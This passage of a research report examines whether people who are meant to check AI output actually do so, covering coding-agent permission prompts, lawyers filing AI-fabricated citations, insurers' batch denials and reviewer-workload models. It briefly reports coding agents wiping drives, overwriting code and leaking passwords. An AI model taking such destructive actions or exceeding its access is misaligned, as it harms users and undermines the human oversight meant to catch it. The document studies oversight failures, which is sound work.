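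The 61 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who often approve just one of the seven types of action without a close look. The shares for individual types ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside services. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable, so they treat the answers as describing a habit rather than a mistake. They didn't ask about rules that approve commands in advance.

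Other results fit this charitable reading less well. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

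Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were, however, less likely to approve four of the seven types without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also simply be more likely to inspect diffs.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. In the survey, 107 people answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer.

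| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Check write, delete or privilege requests more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

On this account, most people save their attention for requests that could do harm. This is reasonable when most prompts are routine, but it works only if people can spot the dangerous request at a glance. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to, or didn't try. The two groups differ, but people also tend to overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues think more than a third have probably become less careful.

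Some interviewees also skipped checks for less considered reasons. One practitioner stopped caring after a run of similar requests, and said "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. As far as the interviews show, neither broke a rule by doing this.

Some developers may supervise agents by watching them work instead of reading each approval prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupted it more. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent said they step in to redirect or stop an agent while it works. Watching is a sensible substitute for reading prompts when the work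 is easy to undo, but a poor one when a command can erase a folder before anyone reacts.

### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Agents had wiped drives, overwritten code and leaked passwords. Among the harmful cases and attacks with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved damage that was at least partly permanent.

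Zhong and colleagues counted the user's review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports, usually alongside failures by the AI model or the software around it. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't contain enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both.

Most people in the 80 reports had given up the check in advance to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Whether that was reasonable depends on how often such sessions end in damage. Public reports don't show this, because people rarely write one when nothing goes wrong. For the same reason, 105 out of 290 is not a failure rate for human review.

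In the other 31 cases, reading the prompt might not have helped. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. A developer who considers that line carefully and approves it has made a mistake in Reason's sense, because they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Obeying a company rule to read every prompt would not have prevented it.

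## Do professionals who are required to check AI output check it?

Developers who approve a command without reading it usually break no rule, because nobody has told them to. But a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for the cases it cites, and when one of those cases turns out not to exist, the judge often asks whether the lawyer checked. The lawyers' answers are the strongest evidence that human review of AI output fails because reviewers break rules.

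### The duty to check a citation

The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that her court, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, then considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text. It issued a reminder instead, because existing rules already required lawyers to give courts accurate information. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took the similar view that lawyers may use AI to draft, and that they break the rules only when they sign and file something false. The court warned lawyers to read everything they cite, regardless of who or what drafted the brief.

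Professionals' duties to check AI output mostly concern whether the result is correct. A law librarian quoted in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) saw no consensus on the ethics of using AI beyond "You have to make sure it's correct". A lawyer who reads every case but misunderstands one may therefore also breach the duty, so a court's finding of misconduct doesn't establish that the violation was deliberate.

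Newer rules explicitly require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Florida rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. According to *Commit or Abstain* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed a similar requirement, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated. Under such rules, lawyers who skip the check will find it harder to claim they didn't know it was required.

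### How many invented citations reach court

The usual source for the number of cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

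Lawyers account for a minority of these. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. There were 4 entries involving US lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download. The steep increase came after June 2023, when the judge in *Mata* fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

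The worldwide count began to fall during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Most of the decline came after Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse and after *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) described steady growth in June.

Part of the decline may be due to delays, because Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them and courts are slow to issue them. In *Fletcher*, the sanction came about five months after the lawyer's brief.

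Charlotin mainly attributes the fall to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the falling count doesn't show that lawyers are checking more. Suppose a lawyer never opens the cases she cites, and her AI tool improves from inventing a case in one brief in ten to one in twenty. She will file half as many invented cases, although her skip rate is still 1. The earlier rise is also ambiguous, because the number of lawyers using AI was growing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

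AI errors are also becoming harder to spot. Elrod noted that they are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to a real case. The Ninth Circuit thought such errors were more likely to get past lawyers and judges, because finding them can require reading the source closely. The database may therefore miss a growing share of the errors that lawyers let through.

### What lawyers told judges

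An invented case is easy to catch because a lawyer who looks up the citation finds either nothing or a different case. A fake citation that reaches the court is therefore good evidence that nobody looked it up. This is the main reason to think that more of these failures come from lawyers skipping the check than from lawyers checking and missing the error.

Lawyers' own accounts support the same conclusion. For *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, 404 Media reporters reviewed court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer gave an explanation or apology. The table classifies six of them.

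| What the lawyer told the court | Were the citations checked? | Likely type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina: was in haste and naive about the technology | No | Situational violation, or a mistake about the tool |
| Florida: read a paralegal's draft but not the authorities in it | No | Violation, unless he thought the paralegal's work was enough |
| New York: did not check a clerk's citations after the death of a spouse | No | Lapse or violation |
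| Indiana: had three days and no time to review a paralegal's draft carefully | Not carefully | Situational violation |
| Louisiana: verified the cases with an AI-assisted research tool | Yes, with the wrong tool | Mistake |
| Michigan: lost the internet connection close to a midnight deadline | Partly | Slip or lapse |

Blaming an assistant was the most common explanation 404 Media found. More recent admissions are similar. *Commit or Abstain* mentions an October 2026 federal case in which someone who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

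These statements come from people who were trying to limit their punishment. An admission that they didn't check is fairly credible, because it counts against them. The reasons they give deserve more doubt, because haste or illness is easier to excuse than habit. So there is often good evidence that a lawyer skipped the check, but what the lawyer knew and intended at the time is largely inferred.

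Ignorance of the technology is a common defence. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they did not know AI could fabricate information, or that they had treated it like a curated legal database. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found the same misunderstanding in many of them.

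Automation bias can lead to a violation as well as an error. A lawyer who trusted ChatGPT in this way misjudged the risk, but lawyers have a duty to check a case before citing it, wherever the citation came from. If the lawyer knew about that duty and skipped the check because the tool seemed reliable, the lawyer committed a violation in the false belief that it was safe. Reason classed the Chernobyl operators' actions the same way.

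Ignorance of the risks has also become a less believable excuse over time. Elrod wrote that lawyers can certainly no longer plead it. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He must have known about the risk by then. It is natural to infer that he still hadn't compared his argument with the cases.

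Pfefferkorn found that 90 per cent of the firms in her cases were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer. She thinks heavy caseloads and a lack of support make it harder for lawyers in such firms to meet their duty to check AI output. If so, many of their skipped checks would be situational violations. But small practices also make up most of the legal profession, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers check less often than those at large firms.

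### A firm that did not normally check

*LNU v. Blanche* comes closest to a documented routine violation. The two lawyers in the case worked at an immigration firm where law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments and found the supporting cases. The firm prohibited AI and required these writers to check their citations. The lawyers told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" when they review a draft, and one of them said that no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in this draft. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist. The court found five more citations to non-existent cases in briefs that one of the lawyers had filed elsewhere.

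The word "normally" indicates a habit rather than a single lapse. *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026) reports that the judges called the admission an "extraordinary confession". Still, the lawyers may have believed that telling the writers to check met their duty. If so, they were mistaken about what the rule required, though the court held them responsible anyway.

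The lawyers conceded that the writers had probably used AI despite the ban and failed to check the citations. If so, the writers broke two of the firm's explicit rules. But the lawyers were inferring what other people had done, and had an interest in sharing the blame.

The firm nominally had two checks, one by the writers and one by the lawyers. But the lawyers relied on the writers, so every invented case that the writers let through would get past the lawyers too. Reliability analysts call this complete dependence. The government's lawyers could also have caught the two invented cases, but their reply to the brief did not mention them.

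The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months. It said the penalty was severe mainly because they afterwards repeatedly blamed typing or copying errors and denied that anyone had used AI. In *Mata*, too, the judge found bad faith partly because the lawyers stood by the fake cases after others had challenged them. A heavy penalty is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer deliberately skipped the original check.

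Judges sometimes infer that a lawyer skipped the check. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the court asked how she had verified the brief, she did not describe any steps, and the judges concluded that she had taken none. That conclusion is reasonable, but a lawyer who checked the AI's output with a second AI tool could also have missed all 21 errors, as the Louisiana lawyer's account suggests.

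In a passage of *LNU v. Blanche* quoted by the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit said that a competent lawyer must do more than confirm that the cases are real and roughly on the right subject. By that standard, a lawyer who only looks up the case names, and so doesn't notice that a real case fails to support the argument, would have skipped the required check rather than done it and missed the error.

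### Sullivan & Cromwell

Firms with formal controls have had the same problem. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised for errors in an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities. In a letter dated 18 April, the partner Andrew Dietderich told the judge that the errors included AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

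Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had spotted the errors in Sullivan &amp; Cromwell's court filing. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan &amp; Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes Dietderich saying that Sullivan &amp; Cromwell has comprehensive policies and training requirements. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan &amp; Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review also failed to find the errors.

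Given that training, the people who prepared the motion probably knew that AI invents cases. The reviewers may not have checked the citations, or they may have compared some of them with the sources and missed the differences. They probably didn't check the fabricated citations, because looking them up should have exposed them. For the misquotations, either explanation is plausible.

Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) adds that the firm reviewed all its filings in the matter and found no other errors it attributed to AI. This is some evidence that the lapse was isolated, although the firm was judging its own work.

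### Why these cases give no failure rate

The database includes only lawyers whose work went wrong, so skipped checks can account for most of the failures in it even if lawyers usually check. In a hypothetical example, suppose AI tools invent 1,000 cases in lawyers' drafts. The lawyers don't look up 10 per cent of these cases, and they miss 1 per cent of the fakes they do look up. They therefore file 100 invented cases without checking and another 9 after checking. Skipped checks account for 92 per cent of the failures, even though the lawyers did 90 per cent of the checks. If they skipped only 1 per cent of the checks, skipping would still cause about half of the failures.

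A long list of lawyers who admit that they didn't check is therefore compatible with almost all lawyers checking. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing and how many nobody ever noticed. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's count for the UK, had reached only 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones.

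### Doctors who signed denials in batches

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, covers the best-known case from insurance. It draws on internal documents and interviews with former executives of the US health insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (figures summarised in Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). A former Cigna doctor said "We literally click and submit" and that 50 claims took ten seconds.

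At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If opening a patient's file and considering the claim takes two minutes, the doctors could have done that for at most one claim in a hundred, even if they spent no time on the others. Their skip rate was therefore at least 0.99, unless they singled out the wrongful denials for a closer look. Unlike the figures from the court cases, this one doesn't depend on how many denials were wrong. But it describes a single system, which reporters investigated because former insiders objected to it.

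PxDx was simple matching software. Consumer Action (2023) explains that it compared each diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it and flagged mismatches, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the investigation, long before ChatGPT. Fluent AI text did not persuade the doctors to agree, because they had no text to read unless they opened the file.

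Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approved claims submitted with the correct diagnosis codes. Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state regulations require. Their complaint concerns the company's conduct more than any individual doctor's.

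It is less certain whether the doctors committed violations than whether they read the files. Many US states require an insurer's medical directors to review patients' files, according to Becker's. But a former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that his team had worried about a legal grey zone and that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. A doctor who believed the lawyers had cleared the process would not have knowingly broken a rule. Any violation would also be unusual, because the doctors would have broken the law by following their employer's procedure.

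### Paid raters who use chatbots

Wen and colleagues measured honest mistakes, but people who produce data for AI companies can also undermine it by passing the work to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers it studied on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model to summarise research abstracts. The estimate was based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text.

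These figures are not a rate of rule-breaking. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), separates chatbot use from rule-breaking. When workers received no instructions about chatbots, about 30 per cent used one, which broke no rule the researchers had set. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder (for example, by disabling copy and paste) cut the share by about half, to roughly 15 per cent. The lower figure is the better estimate of violations, although some of those workers may not have read the request.

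The follow-up also found that workers who had been asked to avoid chatbots wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A worker who thinks a chatbot does the job better may see little harm in using one.

Neither study measured people who judge AI output. Raters plausibly behave similarly, since they have the same incentive to finish quickly, but this is an inference. Raters who used chatbots would also be harder to catch, because they often submit only a score or a choice between two answers, which leaves no prose for a classifier to examine. Chatbots have also improved greatly since 2023, so workers now have more to gain from using them. If a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the human check the company paid for is only one AI system's opinion of another.

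### Employees in general

Surveys can reach people whose shortcuts never caused visible problems. The largest is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covered 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. More than 32,000 of them were workers. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66 per cent had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy.

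The first figure doesn't measure how often people skip checking. The Australian summary words the survey item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". Someone who did this once with ideas for a team lunch could truthfully agree, and so could someone who does it every day with financial reports.

The second figure also doesn't show how many people broke a rule about checking. The policy breaches included uploading sensitive company information to public tools such as ChatGPT, which has nothing to do with reviewing output. In the Australian results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57 per cent had relied on unevaluated output and 44 per cent had contravened a policy. If both percentages describe the same group of workers, anywhere from 1 to 44 per cent could have done both. Even those workers may have broken a policy about confidential data at an employer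 with no rule about checking.

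## Does time pressure produce mistakes or skipped checks?

Pharmacists, lawyers and developers have all blamed skipped checks on a lack of time. But a hurried reviewer can also check every item, but badly. Spending less time on each item raises the miss rate, *m*, while approving some items unread raises the skip rate, *s*. Methods such as SPAR-H don't separate these two effects.

### How much checking fits into a shift

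Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company has 400 AI-drafted decisions to approve in a six-hour shift. That gives her 54 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, she has time for 90 of them, or 22.5 per cent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, gives the general condition for a real review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the reviewer time available. Here *V* × *L* is 1,600 minutes and *C* is 360, so the reviewer has less than a quarter of the time she needs. Training that cut the check to three minutes would only raise the number of proper checks to 120.

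She could check everything briefly or check some decisions properly and skip the rest. Which of these lets fewer faults through depends on how quickly checking pays off. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of review catches less than the one before. Applied to outputs that contain a fault, their formula gives the miss rate after *t* minutes as

*m*(*t*) = *b* + (1 − *b*)*e*^(−*κt*),

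where *b* is the share of faults that no amount of review would catch and *κ* is the reviewer's skill. Let *b* be 0.1 and *κ* be 0.55 (both made up). The reviewer then misses 20 per cent of faults in a four-minute check and 65 per cent in 54 seconds. If she checks all 400 decisions briefly, *F* is 0.65. If she checks 90 properly and skips the rest, *F* is 0.775 + 0.225 × 0.2, or 0.82.

Brief checks do better on these assumptions, but they do worse if each check takes some time before it can catch anything. In the last column of the table, the reviewer spends the first minute opening the file, catching nothing. A full four-minute check still misses 20 per cent of faults.

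| Decisions checked | Time on each | *F* if checking pays off at once | *F* if opening the file takes a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54 seconds | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 144 | 2.5 minutes | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 4 minutes | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With the slow file, she does best by skipping most decisions and also hurrying the rest.

The table assumes faults are spread evenly. If the reviewer could pick out 90 decisions that contained half the faults, *s* would be 0.5 and *F* would be 0.6, better than any plan in the table. Many people try to choose which outputs to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified what an AI told them, and 51 per cent said they checked selectively. One checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me". That catches faults that look odd but misses those in plausible, confidently worded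 answers.

The two ways of coping should produce different patterns in review times and accuracy. If the reviewer hurries everything, her times will cluster around 54 seconds and she will do worse on every kind of decision. If she skips checks, most of her times will be a few seconds and a smaller group will be near four minutes. She will be as accurate as ever on the decisions she checks, and only as accurate as the AI on the others. The average time could be almost the same in both cases, so an employer who looks only at the average can't tell whether she is hurrying or skipping.

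Reviewers can be short of time even when the total checking time is less than the shift, because work arrives unevenly. In the queueing model that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If decisions arrive at random and each takes exactly four minutes to check, a reviewer who receives 80 decisions per six hours is busy 89 per cent of the time, and a decision waits 16 minutes on average. At 87 decisions, about 9 per cent more, she is busy 97 per cent of the time and the average wait more than triples, to 58 minutes.

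### Experiments with deadlines

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of a deadline on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

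| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers abandoned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. The countdown made people rely more on the AI and made their errors larger when they went wrong, but it didn't make them abandon correct answers more often. The finding about larger errors is fragile because it rests on 19 cases in each condition. The extra reliance wasn't clearly harmful, since people in a hurry with the AI's help had a slightly smaller average error than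 people working alone without a countdown.

This looks like hurried checking rather than skipped checks, but the experiment's design made skipping unlikely. Each image had its own ten seconds, so participants could not skip one and spend the time saved on another. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in real pathology usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. A pathologist with many slides can choose which ones to check properly.

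Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. Developers in the one-hour group used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6 per cent of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9 per cent in the four-hour group. They rejected it in 15.6 per cent of interactions, compared with 22.8 per cent in the four-hour group.

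These results are consistent with skipped checks, but a developer can also read code carefully and then use it unchanged. Padmakumar and colleagues did not measure how many faults got through. They also relied on an AI model to label the interactions, and its labels matched those of human judges about 80 per cent of the time. The experiment does show that a deadline makes people more likely to use the AI's output unchanged. Even so, developers with only an hour did this in just a quarter of their interactions.

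Hackathons, where teams build software in a day or two, provide a less controlled example. Some participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) normally had the AI write code in small pieces that they could review. Under pressure, they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. This resembles a violation because they knew how to check the code properly and chose not to, although they broke only a rule they had set for themselves.

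Other research suggests that extra time doesn't always help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. People need time to consider advice as well as to doubt it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice. Nobody assigned them more or less time, so the slow decisions may have been the ones they were already unsure about.

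The best evidence from ordinary work comes from patent examiners. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research, not involving AI, on examiners who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. The examiners still open the applications, so this is closer to hurried checking than to skipped checks. They also can't easily skip an application, because each one needs a written decision. A reviewer who can approve an AI's output with one click can skip the check more easily.

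### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21.

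The number of changes across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

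The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This is the pattern we would expect from someone who does a fixed number of careful reviews and lets the rest through. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human review, not by reviewing faster. Changes that did get a human comment took longer to finish than before. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

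A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. The share of changes without a real human check was therefore between 32 per cent, which had no human review, and 79 per cent, which had no human comment. Reviewers may also have hurried, reading the changes they approved without comment more quickly than they used to. He and colleagues measured how long changes waited, including time in a queue, but not how long anyone spent reading them.

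He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, and found them no less likely to get a human review. This suggests that the company's reviewers skipped reviews more because of the volume of work than because they trusted AI code (automation bias).

Many of the unreviewed changes were probably not violations either, because late in the study the company itself began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

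The code did not obviously get worse either. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures miss security holes and faults nobody has noticed yet. But they are a reason not to assume that every missing human review was a missed chance to catch a fault, especially when an automated check replaced it.

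Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the same pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, for which they interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. They report that the number and size of AI-assisted changes can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not find it easier to keep up, although those under the most pressure may be more likely to use it.

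Newman and colleagues asked respondents whether their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Of those who answered, 71 per cent said they had and 14 per cent disagreed. A reviewer who asks whether a change solves the right problem, and leaves the details to an automated tool, may be making good use of limited time. But if the team still requires a person to read every line, she has skipped a required check.

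### When checking less makes sense

A reviewer can have good reasons to check less. Suppose a check costs *c*, an output is faulty with probability *p*, and a fault that gets through costs *H*. A check catches a fault with probability 1 − *m*, so it is worth doing only if

*p*(1 − *m*)*H* > *c*.

In the hypothetical hospital, 2 per cent of letters contain a wrong dose. If a check takes four minutes and catches 80 per cent of the wrong doses, it saves time overall when a wrong dose would take up more than 4/(0.02 × 0.8) = 250 minutes of somebody's time. If the tool improved until only 0.2 per cent of letters were wrong, this threshold would rise to 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. The check would still be worthwhile because a wrong dose can kill someone. Checking every draft for a typing error that takes five minutes to fix would not be worthwhile at either error rate.

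The same reasoning applies to how often someone should look in on an AI agent as it works. Suppose the agent goes off track at random, *λ* times an hour on average, and each hour it spends off track costs *h*. If a person looks every *T* hours, the looking costs *c*/*T* per hour. Each failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average before the person notices, which adds about *λhT*/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

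*T* = √(2*c*/*λh*).

If checking takes one minute, the agent makes an error once every ten hours, and each hour it keeps working after an error takes an hour to repair, the person should check about every 35 minutes. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, they should check half as often, about every 69 minutes.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied people monitoring automated systems, argued that the best checking frequency falls in this way as a system becomes more reliable. In their view, a missed fault does not show that someone was complacent, because even a person who checks at the best rate will miss some. Showing complacency would require evidence that the person checked less often than they should have.

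Bartolucci and Vivo extend the argument to reviewers with a queue. When other work is waiting, time spent on one draft also delays everything behind it. They calculate that reviewers should respond by letting more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and spending less time on the risky ones they still check. In their model, time pressure therefore produces both skipped and hurried checks, even in reviewers who act sensibly. This is a mathematical result about what reviewers should do, and they did not test whether real reviewers do it.

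The calculation also doesn't specify who bears the consequences of a missed error. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, faults that get through come back to the same team as extra work, so the team has a reason to catch them. In the hospital, the doctor saves the four minutes, but the patient takes the wrong dose. Skipping the check may therefore be rational for her but do more harm than good overall, and she can't learn the true value of *p* if she signs letters without reading them. Even when skipping is the best policy for everyone, it is still a violation if the rule requires the check, so the sensible response is to change the rule.

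### Can someone violate a rule they cannot follow?

The insurance reviewer with 400 decisions cannot check them all. Reason would call her approvals of unread decisions situational violations, but it may be unfair to call them violations at all. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel contrasts work as rule-makers imagine it with work as people do it. In his account, people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency, and the same adjustments that usually get the work done occasionally cause an accident. If so, calling them violations only when something goes wrong would explain very little.

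The label can also misplace the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's argument that a person overseeing a machine can become a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the faulty system stays in use.

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, that companies treat users of AI agents as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. Their argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A pause button, for example, doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to carry it out.

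Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". His clearest example is an AI tool that finds tumours from patterns in a scan that no doctor can see. If a rule required doctors to verify the tool's findings by eye, they couldn't comply however much time they had.

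Another of Htin's examples is weaker. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin is right that people watching a reliable machine lose attention, and that Uber had designed the job. But even if perfect attention was impossible, the driver could have chosen not to stream a show.

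### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that many checks on general-purpose AI are impossible for an economic reason. An older police system might have produced a risk score, which an officer could weigh against what else they knew about the case, but a general-purpose model writes the analysis. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out, and then they no longer need the AI. Relins and Birks therefore consider it incoherent to promise both the time savings of automation and the safety of a full human check.

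This is convincing for a summary of a long case file. A summary can mislead by leaving out one witness statement, and the officer can discover the omission only by reading the file. Research can be similar. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that checking an AI's contribution may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment, and that the length of the output doesn't indicate how long this takes.

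Many checks take much less time than the work itself. Looking up whether a court case exists takes a minute, and comparing a dose with a chart is quicker than writing the letter. If a letter takes ten minutes to write and four to check, AI still saves the doctor up to six minutes per letter when she checks every one. But if the hospital plans as if AI saved all ten minutes and fills them with extra letters, she won't have time to check them all. The hospital could fix this by changing its staffing plan.

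### What an overloaded reviewer can still do

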